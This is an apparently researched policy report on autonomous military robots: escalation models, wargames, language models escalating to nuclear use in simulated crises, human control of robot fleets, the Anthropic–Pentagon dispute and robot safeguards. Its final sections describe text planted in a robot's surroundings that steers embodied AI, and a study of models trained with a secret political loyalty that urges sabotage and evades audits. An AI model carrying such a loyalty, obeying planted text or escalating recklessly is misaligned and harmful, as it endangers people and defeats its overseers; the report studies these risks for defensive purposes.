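Ten seconds is realistic for jamming, cyberattacks or robots already within range of each other, but not for most drone raids. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 minutes to reach a target 30 kilometres away, however quickly its software launches it. The danger of a three-minute escalation is therefore greatest where the forces are already mixed together, such as in a crowded strait.

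The model also assumes that both sides keep responding in the same proportion. If B responds at 0.7 times the intensity of A's last action, intensity falls by 16 percent a round and halves in about four rounds, even though A's policy hasn't changed. Restraint by one side can therefore stop escalation if the product of the two sides' response multipliers is below 1.

Real forces have thresholds too. A robot might ignore jamming for ten seconds, then fire a missile if it continues. Thresholds can stop a small incident from escalating at all, but they can also make escalation sudden instead of gradual.

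The supply of drones also limits the exchange. If A has 1,000 attack drones and launches ten in its first salvo, it will have used 843 after 12 salvos and won't have enough for the thirteenth, due four minutes after the first. The exchange between robots would then end by itself. But both governments would have lost most of their drones before they could hold a meeting, and might have to decide whether to use missiles or crewed aircraft instead.

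The model also leaves out orders to stop. If A's commander halts his robots after one minute, intensity is only about 2.3 times its original level. A working halt is far more useful in the first minute than in the third, but someone has to notice the problem and have a way to reach the machines.

### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) tested these ideas in a wargame. In its imagined future, China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and everyone has autonomous forces. An account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan gives the moves:

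1. The United States hacks a Chinese aircraft carrier to cut it off from the AI that advises China's forces. This achieves little, because the carrier isn't very modern.
2. Japan and the United States hold exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watches.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans can't see the point of it, and the blockade fails.
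4. China tries to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship is sunk.
5. Japan and the United States send forces to hunt China's submarines. China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sink a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard.
6. China fires missiles at both fleets and causes casualties. The fleets withdraw and China declares victory. The American players say they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

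The submarine's crew were the first people to die. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that "it was a different game after that". Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The published moves show that the escalation was inadvertent more clearly than they show that speed caused it. China apparently saw attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk, but its opponents responded by sinking a crewed submarine. The AI's odd blockade confused the Americans. Both problems could also arise in a crisis that lasts for weeks, because neither requires a machine to act in seconds.

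Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. This is like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which works only if the other driver sees it. A rival can't see a software setting from outside the way it can see an aircraft carrier, and it may not believe an announcement about the setting.

According to the Sasakawa account, RAND found escalation less likely when people make most of the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. It found escalation more likely, and mistakes more serious, when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the more cautious side lost the initiative, so an army that looked only at who won might conclude that it should hand more decisions to AI.

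One game can show that such a sequence is plausible but not how likely it is, and different players might have ended it at the blockade. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues more generally that earlier games about AI and escalation gave players a new perspective but didn't test anything.

CSIS ran crisis games as an experiment in 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. All faced the same crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, but only half, chosen at random, knew how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' choices, and most players in both groups combined diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures.

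This is useful evidence that experienced people don't panic at the mention of AI. But the games compared players who knew about the rival's AI with players who didn't, rather than a crisis with AI and one without. With 29 players, they could also have missed a moderate effect. And people made all the decisions at the pace of a discussion, so the result is weak evidence about machines that respond to each other before any discussion begins.

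A related objection, from another RAND study, is that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail and usually only enables the failure. The study found the greatest risk where several technologies together make old sources of conflict worse. Autonomous forces might therefore change little in a quiet region but a lot in the Taiwan Strait, alongside jamming, cyberattacks and fast missiles.

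### Losing a machine instead of a crew

The best reason to think that robots could make crises safer is that losing one kills nobody, so leaders can more easily hold back. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested this idea directly.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 players with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and for the other three it was a plane whose four crew members died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

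None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed a strike anyway, the chance of this split would be 1 in 35. The discussions also differed. An officer whose team had lost the drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", while an officer on a team that had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off".

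Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers using a similar scenario. On average, they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued, so the effect does not depend only on deaths.

Real incidents fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States answered with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. The two Turkish shootdowns are a less controlled comparison than the wargames, because the jet came second and Russia may have been reacting to both losses.

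The findings concern remotely piloted drones, but losing an autonomous drone should matter no more, because neither kind carries a crew. The findings are harder to extend to fighting at machine speed. Leaders can hold back only if they get the chance to decide, and Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to do so. In that time, two robot forces that each took ten seconds to respond could respond to each other 180 times.

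The effect also protects people only on the side that loses the robot. If an autonomous drone misfires and kills 20 sailors, their government may not believe that a malfunction was to blame. Lin-Greenberg notes that repeated drone losses could also weaken a state's restraint, especially if it has few drones to spare.

### Whether cheap force makes wars easier to start

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the opposite effect. When robots replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's soldiers die, so a leader risks less political damage by starting a war. They argue that this makes small conflicts between major powers more likely, and that any of these could grow. They don't test this argument with an experiment.

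Both sides may be right, because they describe different stages. Lin-Greenberg accepts that states use drones more readily than crewed aircraft, and he found in another wargame that players may also be more willing to shoot drones down. In his book, as described in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that incidents are more frequent but less serious.

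The total risk depends on the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, and each has a 0.3 percent chance of starting a war. The yearly risk is then about 3 percent. If drones cut the chance per incident to 0.1 percent but raise the number of incidents to 40, the risk rises to about 4 percent. With 20 incidents, it would fall to about 2 percent. No one has measured these numbers for any pair of states, so the wargames can't show whether drones make war more or less likely overall.

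Recent conflicts give some support to both views. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of them down and Poland asked to consult its allies, but no NATO member struck Russia. Twenty crewed bombers would almost certainly have caused a much more dangerous crisis, but Russia would also have been much less likely to send them.

Four months earlier, India and Pakistan had fought the first conflict between nuclear-armed states in which both made heavy use of drones. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India launched strikes on Pakistan on 7 May. Both sides then sent waves of drones, but this did not keep the conflict from escalating to more dangerous weapons. On 10 May the two countries attacked each other's air bases with missiles and then agreed to a ceasefire.

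On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. The attack put very few Ukrainians at risk, but Russia could not treat it as minor. A robot's low price is a poor guide to how the state it attacks will respond, because that state is responding to the loss of its bombers. Russia continued its large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities but did not use nuclear weapons.

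Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 with soldiers and tanks, so the growing use of self-targeting drones in the war isn't evidence that autonomy makes wars easier to start. It also isn't evidence that machine-speed escalation is unlikely, because most of those drones only find and destroy a target, whereas the three-minute scenario requires systems that can respond to an enemy's move by launching a bigger attack.

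### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders who have to keep up with robots may turn to AI for advice. Several studies have tested how language models, which could give such advice, behave in a crisis, but they did not test the robots themselves.

In an early simulation from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models act for invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some developed arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The models they tested are now several generations old.

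Lamparth and colleagues compared models from the same period with 214 human experts, who played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. It may be more worrying that the human teams' recommendations did not change significantly with what they were told about the autonomous weapon's accuracy or its crew's training.

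In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given escalation level.

| Model | Signalled with nuclear forces | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
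|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 14% |

The last column needs care because Payne's rules sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents, and only the player affected knew that it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from this rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Its deliberate escalation still contributed to both wars, since an accident is much more dangerous when a player is already close to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

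The models could also make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did. They sometimes became less violent, but the most accommodating move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. A deadline also gave a losing model advance notice of when its defeat would become final. That is different from having only ten seconds to think, so the result doesn't directly show the effect fast robots would have on an AI adviser.

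In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. They rarely chose actual use; Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

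The two studies used different tasks as well as different models. Jensen and colleagues posed separate questions, while Payne's models faced an opponent for up to 40 turns, with a history of threats and broken promises. A model that seems restrained when it answers one question may still escalate over a long exchange, just as replies at 1.1 times the previous attack each look moderate but compound over many rounds.

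Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so even a government with a copy of its rival's AI adviser could not be sure what advice the rival would get. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, so a model that behaves well when tested as an adviser to one country may behave differently when advising another.

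### Populous states and industrial states

If many states adopt robots at once, military power will depend less on how many soldiers a country can recruit and more on how many robots it can build. Suppose a populous state has 100 million people, an industrial state has 20 million, and each can put 1 percent of its people in uniform. The populous state then has 1 million soldiers and the industrial state has 200,000. Suppose also that the populous state builds 400,000 robots a year and the industrial state builds 4 million. If each robot lasts a year and four do the work of one soldier, the populous state's robots do the work of 100,000 soldiers and the industrial state's do the work of 1 million.

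| | Soldiers | Robots, counted as soldiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populous state | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Industrial state | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |

Both states have become stronger, but the populous state's five-to-one advantage has disappeared. This result depends heavily on how many robots it takes to replace a soldier. If it took 40, the populous state would still be ahead by more than three to one.

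Countries with ageing populations and strong manufacturing, such as South Korea, Japan and Germany, would probably gain from such a change. Populous countries with little industry, such as Ethiopia, would probably lose. China has both people and factories, and its lead in installing industrial robots suggests that it could gain more than any other country. However, Ukraine has built millions of drones during a war, many of them with Chinese parts. For simple machines, access to components may therefore matter more than a large industrial base, though buying components leaves a country dependent on its suppliers.

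The transition to autonomous forces could be more dangerous than its outcome. A populous state that expects to lose its advantage within five years has a reason to settle a border dispute by force now. The industrial state might promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would bind it to that promise. James Fearon described this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It can arise even when neither government is irrational or aggressive.

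Robots could also make it harder to know who is ahead. Satellites can help count factories and tanks, but they can't show whether an overnight software update made 100,000 drones twice as effective. Two governments that disagree about who would win are less likely to agree on a compromise.

Poorer states would lose a means of deterrence as well. A country that can't defeat an invader can still threaten to kill so many of the invader's soldiers that the invasion isn't worth it. That threat is much weaker against an invader that sends robots. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect defenders in this position to turn to asymmetric warfare or terrorism, which would kill the attacker's civilians instead of its soldiers.

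## Who can in practice command a robot force

A government can own a million robots and still be unable to direct them. An enemy may jam the radio link, the operators may have too many machines to watch, or a company may switch off the network that carries the orders. Commanding a robot force requires legal authority, technical control and human control, and different people can hold each of these.

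### Legal authority, technical control and human control

Legal authority is the right to give an order. A person has technical control if the machine accepts their orders, usually because they have the right key or password. Human control is a person's real ability to judge and stop what the machine does.

Each can exist without the other two:

- A colonel has the right to recall a drone, but the enemy has jammed its radio link. The drone can't receive his order, and he can't see what it is doing. He has only legal authority.
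- DJI's servers would have accepted Sammy Azdoufal's commands for nearly 7,000 robot vacuums. He had no right to give them, and he couldn't have followed what was happening in 7,000 homes. He had only technical control.
- A security robot pins the wrong man against a wall. A passer-by sees the mistake and can pull out the battery, although she has no authority over the robot and its software wouldn't take an order from her. She has only human control.

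The captain of an infantry company usually has legal authority, technical control and human control over his soldiers. He has the right to give orders, his soldiers know his voice, and he can see enough to call them back. In a robot force, a minister may have the legal authority and a software company the technical control, while an operator is supposed to provide the human control.

### How supervision becomes nominal

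Suppose one operator supervises 100 robots. Each robot raises two decisions an hour, and each decision takes 30 seconds to judge properly. The operator would need 6,000 seconds to judge the 200 decisions raised each hour, but an hour has only 3,600 seconds. Even working without a pause, the operator could supervise at most 60 robots.

Delays begin well before that limit, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 30 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as 30 × *b* / (2 × (1 − *b*)) seconds, where *b* is the share of the hour the operator is busy.

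| Robots | Work per hour | Share of the hour | Average wait before the operator looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,800 seconds | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 50 | 3,000 seconds | 83% | 75 seconds |
| 57 | 3,420 seconds | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |
| 60 | 3,600 seconds | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 100 | 6,000 seconds | 167% | Keeps growing |

Battles make this worse because they produce many requests at once. If 60 robots meet an enemy column and all request a decision at the same time, the last one waits 29.5 minutes. Waymo's remote helpers faced the same kind of backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

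With 100 robots, the operator is 80 decisions behind after the first hour. The operator could keep up by spending 18 seconds on each decision, but that is even less than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender's users. The army could instead let a robot go ahead if nobody answers in time, but then at least 40 percent of the decisions would go unreviewed. Either way, the army could still truthfully say that a person supervises every robot.

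A second operator would make the workload manageable, but armies want robots partly because they are short of people. Better software could also reduce the workload by referring fewer decisions to the operator. If each robot referred one decision every two hours, one operator could supervise 240 robots. But the software would then determine which cases were doubtful enough to need a person, and if it mistook a bus for a troop carrier with high confidence, it would not refer the case to the operator.

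Supervision can fail even when there are few decisions to make. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The battery crews could in principle have prevented the launches. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

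### Approving an area instead of a target

Armies can avoid a queue of approval requests by approving attacks in advance for an area, a period or a type of target. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. A commander decides where and when to send it, but nobody chooses which radar it hits.

One approval that covers 100 robots for two hours replaces 400 separate decisions, which would take an operator three hours and 20 minutes. The commander can spend 20 minutes on that approval, studying recent pictures of the area and consulting a lawyer. He may well understand the area much better than the overloaded operator would, but he will know nothing about the individual targets.

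The person who approves the attack can no longer judge whatever changes afterward. A tank crew may climb out to surrender, or an ambulance may stop beside the tank. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and an assessment made at 8:00 may be wrong by 9:30.

How serious this is depends on how quickly conditions in the area change. Little may change in two hours on a stretch of sea with no civilian ships, but a town can change within minutes. An approval limited to one field and ten minutes could therefore preserve more human control than having an operator click "approve" every 18 seconds.

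### Jamming and recall

Jamming can cut off a robot that needs a radio link. A robot that works without one can keep operating through jamming, but its own side may be unable to call it back, because a recall is also a radio message.

Designers have to choose in advance what the robot does when the link fails. If it lands or flies home, the enemy can stop an attack just by jamming the link. If it carries on, jamming achieves much less, but a commander who has made a mistake can't correct it.

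Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it usually lands within a minute or two, roughly where the gunners aimed it. A drone that can search for three hours and cannot be recalled leaves much more time for the situation to change. If an army launches it at 11:00 and a ceasefire begins at noon, the drone could still attack at 13:30.

Russia and Ukraine fly some drones that are controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable trailing behind them. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot still receives video and can break off the attack. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or snap. Each drone also still needs a pilot, so the cable doesn't solve the shortage of operators.

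An army might also keep people in charge in peacetime and let its robots act alone only when the communications link fails. Exercises would then look reassuring, because human control would disappear mainly in heavy fighting, when jamming is worst and mistakes can do the most harm.

### American, British and Chinese policy

The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before they enter service. The directive does not require a person to pick each target, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is a department policy rather than a law, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

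In June 2026, President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. The deadline passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published an update by early December. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It doesn't specify whether a person must be able to step in before an attack or only afterwards.

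The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts could be accurate, because the official was describing current systems and the doctrine describes future ones. But the example of the operator with 100 robots shows that "human monitoring" might provide little oversight in practice.

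The United States is also changing which officers are responsible for robots. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to spread robotic systems across the armed forces, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command is not expected to be established for about a year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team preparing it issued near-term deadlines two months after the announcement. The announced plans mostly concern buying, testing and adapting robots quickly, and do not specify who would give the robots orders in battle or who could stop them.

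Britain's published policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Either real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand can satisfy this requirement. Semafor says British officials may drop a rule that humans always choose targets. That rule is stricter than the published policy, so it is unclear how much the reported review would change.

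China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them narrowly. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so a drone with a working off switch would not count. China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Beijing has since called for weapons to remain under human control. These statements would still allow many weapons that choose their own targets.

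The Chinese army answers to the Communist Party as well as the state, and the Party worries about losing that control. In January 2026 the army's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia, until then the army's most senior general, of undermining the system that gives Xi Jinping final authority over the armed forces. Robots can't form factions, but like any ruler with robot guards, the Party would have to trust whoever built them. Robots that act alone when their communications are jammed are also awkward for leaders who want decisions to come from the top. These points about robots are inferences from how the Party runs its army. Beijing has not published rules showing how it would reconcile autonomy with central control.

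### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may set limits on what an army does with its technology. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

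On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

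Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It said it accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But it said that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

The Pentagon argued that a vendor should have no veto over lawful military operations. It also feared that a system built on Claude might refuse to work in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that commanders face operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful uses.

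Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally punished it for public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. She also found that the limits on military use were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

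On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

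This latest ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

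The courts' findings about technical control conflict less than they seem. A company may be unable to access a model already running on a classified network but still be able to train the next version to refuse certain tasks before delivering it. The courts differed more over whether the Pentagon had grounds to fear this. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the D.C. majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

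The dispute concerned a language model, and neither ruling depended on whether such models are fit to run weapons. But an army that buys robots faces the same choice about its suppliers. The June memorandum directs agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or materially modify military AI without the government's approval. A contract can make a remote shutdown unlawful, but the supplier may still be able to carry one out. To remove that ability, the army would have to hold the keys itself and check every update. Doing so would also remove one of the parties that might refuse to help with an unlawful order.

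### Dependence on Starlink

A communications company can stop robots without changing their software. Ukraine relies heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, for battlefield communications and for steering some drones and robot boats.

In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Crimea so that robot boats could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, refused. He later said that agreeing would have made the company "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Ukraine had people ready to steer the boats and legal authority over them, but it did not control the network the boats needed. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

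SpaceX has used the same power against Russia. In February 2026 it began blocking terminals in Ukraine that the Ukrainian government had not registered, which cut off Russian units that had been using Starlink without permission.

The network can also fail by accident. On 24 July 2025 Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and SpaceX blamed a failure in the software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said service had stopped along the entire front. This was a common-mode failure, and better relations with Musk would not have prevented it. A second network would help against both deliberate and accidental outages, provided it didn't depend on the same company or equipment.

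SpaceX can cut a drone's Starlink connection, but that doesn't let it choose the drone's target. Robots that navigate and attack by themselves would depend less on Starlink, though their commanders would still need it or another link to recall them.

Suppliers may also influence which robots an army buys. Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, are leading a Pentagon study of future warfare with the former politician Newt Gingrich, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The study will identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions, and a report is due in January 2027. Musk and Luckey know the technology well, but their companies could profit from what they recommend.

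### Accountability when nobody chose the target

Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a school bus. A commander approved the area, an operator launched the drone and engineers trained its software, but none of them chose the bus. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice neither could predict or control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense.

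The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible because they decided to use the weapon in that place. An officer who releases drones over a busy road without knowing how well they recognise buses has been reckless, even if he never chose a bus as a target. The US directive takes this approach by requiring anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the laws of war. The White House memorandum also holds commanders accountable, but in a passage about surveillance, free speech and other civil liberties rather than targeting.

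The reply is most convincing when the commander knows how often the weapon makes mistakes. Suppose tests show one wrong target in every 1,000 attacks. A commander who orders 2,000 attacks should expect about two mistakes, and it is fair to hold him responsible for them, as it would be with inaccurate artillery. Now suppose an overnight update raises the rate to one in 50 and nobody tells him. The same attacks would then produce about 40 mistakes, but he would have no reason to expect more than about two, so much of the blame belongs to whoever approved the update.

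Criminal law is harder to apply. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness is usually not enough. The court can also punish commanders who fail to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but this doesn't cover drones because a drone can't commit a crime. A commander might therefore break his own army's rules without being guilty of a war crime. The state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no court convicts anyone.

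Even a human decision to fire doesn't guarantee accountability. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The warship's captain had decided to fire, but the United States never prosecuted him. It later paid $61.8 million in compensation without accepting legal liability.

Investigators can ask a captain why he fired, but after an attack by an army's robot they would need records of what its sensors detected, which version of the software it was running and who had approved that version. If only the manufacturer could read those records, the army would need the company's help to investigate the attack.

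## Technical limits on robots and fleets, and where they conflict

Designers can limit what a robot can do, who can change its software and how many robots one person can command. Each limit makes some attacks harder, but several make a different danger worse.

### RAND's pyramid

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the protections for robots in a pyramid with three layers.

- Safe design is the base. A robot should cope with damage and software faults. If it can no longer work, it should move somewhere harmless, such as the side of a road, and wait for someone to collect it.
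- Security is the middle layer. Physical protection stops people from adding dangerous equipment or reaching the controls, and cybersecurity keeps hackers out.
- Law is the top layer. It includes liability for makers and sellers, compulsory standards, and bans on the riskiest features, such as weapons on civilian robots.

RAND's main design principle is least functionality, borrowed from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, and regulators should ask for a reason before allowing more. A floor cleaner would have no arms and no computer that could run AGI, so a hijacker who got past every other protection would still control a weak machine. The limits also depend on where the robot is used. RAND would allow robot vacuums in most homes and offices with few rules, but would ban them from military command centres and the Oval Office.

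The principle suits vacuums better than humanoids. People buy a humanoid because one machine can do many jobs, so removing functions also removes much of the reason to buy it.

### Which step of an attack each measure blocks

An attacker has to gain access to the robots, give them instructions, bring them to a target and do damage before anyone stops them. RAND's measures block different steps.

| Measure | What it blocks | How an attacker might get round it |
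|---|---|---|
| Software updates only by cable, at an authorised charging station | Installing hostile code remotely | Tamper with the update before it reaches the stations |
| Encrypted control channel for authorised people only | Sending commands | Steal a key or bribe someone who has one |
| Limits on speed, movement and force | Injuring people or breaking things | Use vehicles that need their speed and weight |
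| Keep-out signals around sensitive sites | Reaching the target | Jam the signal or make the software ignore it |
| Safe shutdown by radio | Continuing the attack | Disable the receiver |
| Status beacons | Approaching without warning | Broadcast a false status |
| No AGI in robot controllers | Improvising on the spot | Send instructions from an AI elsewhere |

Past cases show why no single measure is enough. Sammy Azdoufal could reach thousands of robot vacuums because DJI's servers accepted his ordinary commands without checking which robots he owned. An ownership check on the control channel would have stopped him, but cable-only updates would not have. The Unitree robots encrypted their Bluetooth link, but they all used the same keys, so the encryption did not keep attackers out.

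Some attacks don't require access to a robot's updates or control channel. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a report from Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, describes research in which text placed in a robot's surroundings steered self-driving, drone-landing and tracking systems without a software break-in. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because a robot has to sense its surroundings to operate. Limits on speed and force still reduce the damage, however the attacker got in.

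Keep-out and shutdown signals work against a hijacker only if he can't disable them in software. The receiver could be a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors, but then a walking robot would fall over and a drone would drop out of the sky. RAND wants a robot that is shutting down to avoid people first, then critical infrastructure, and then to go to a safe area. That requires working software, which the hijacker may control. A simple power cutoff is therefore more reliable than a software-controlled shutdown but more dangerous to bystanders.

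The ban on AGI also leaves a gap. RAND would allow a narrow AI that only navigates and carries out tasks, even if an AGI had produced it, provided a person authorised and supervised the work. If the AGI had a secret loyalty, it could pass that loyalty on to the narrow system, and the supervisor would need a way to detect it.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how hard a narrow secret loyalty is to find. They trained open-weight language models of three sizes to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, for example by committing sabotage. Otherwise it behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most one of 100 similar conversations about other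 politicians.

They then tried to expose the loyalty with five ways of questioning the models, and gave the auditor different amounts of information.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| What triggers this loyalty | 0% |
| Whom this loyalty favours | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

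An army could use the last row by testing for a short list of likely beneficiaries, such as the head of state, the supplier's chief executive and each rival government. But most attempts failed even when the auditor had the right name.

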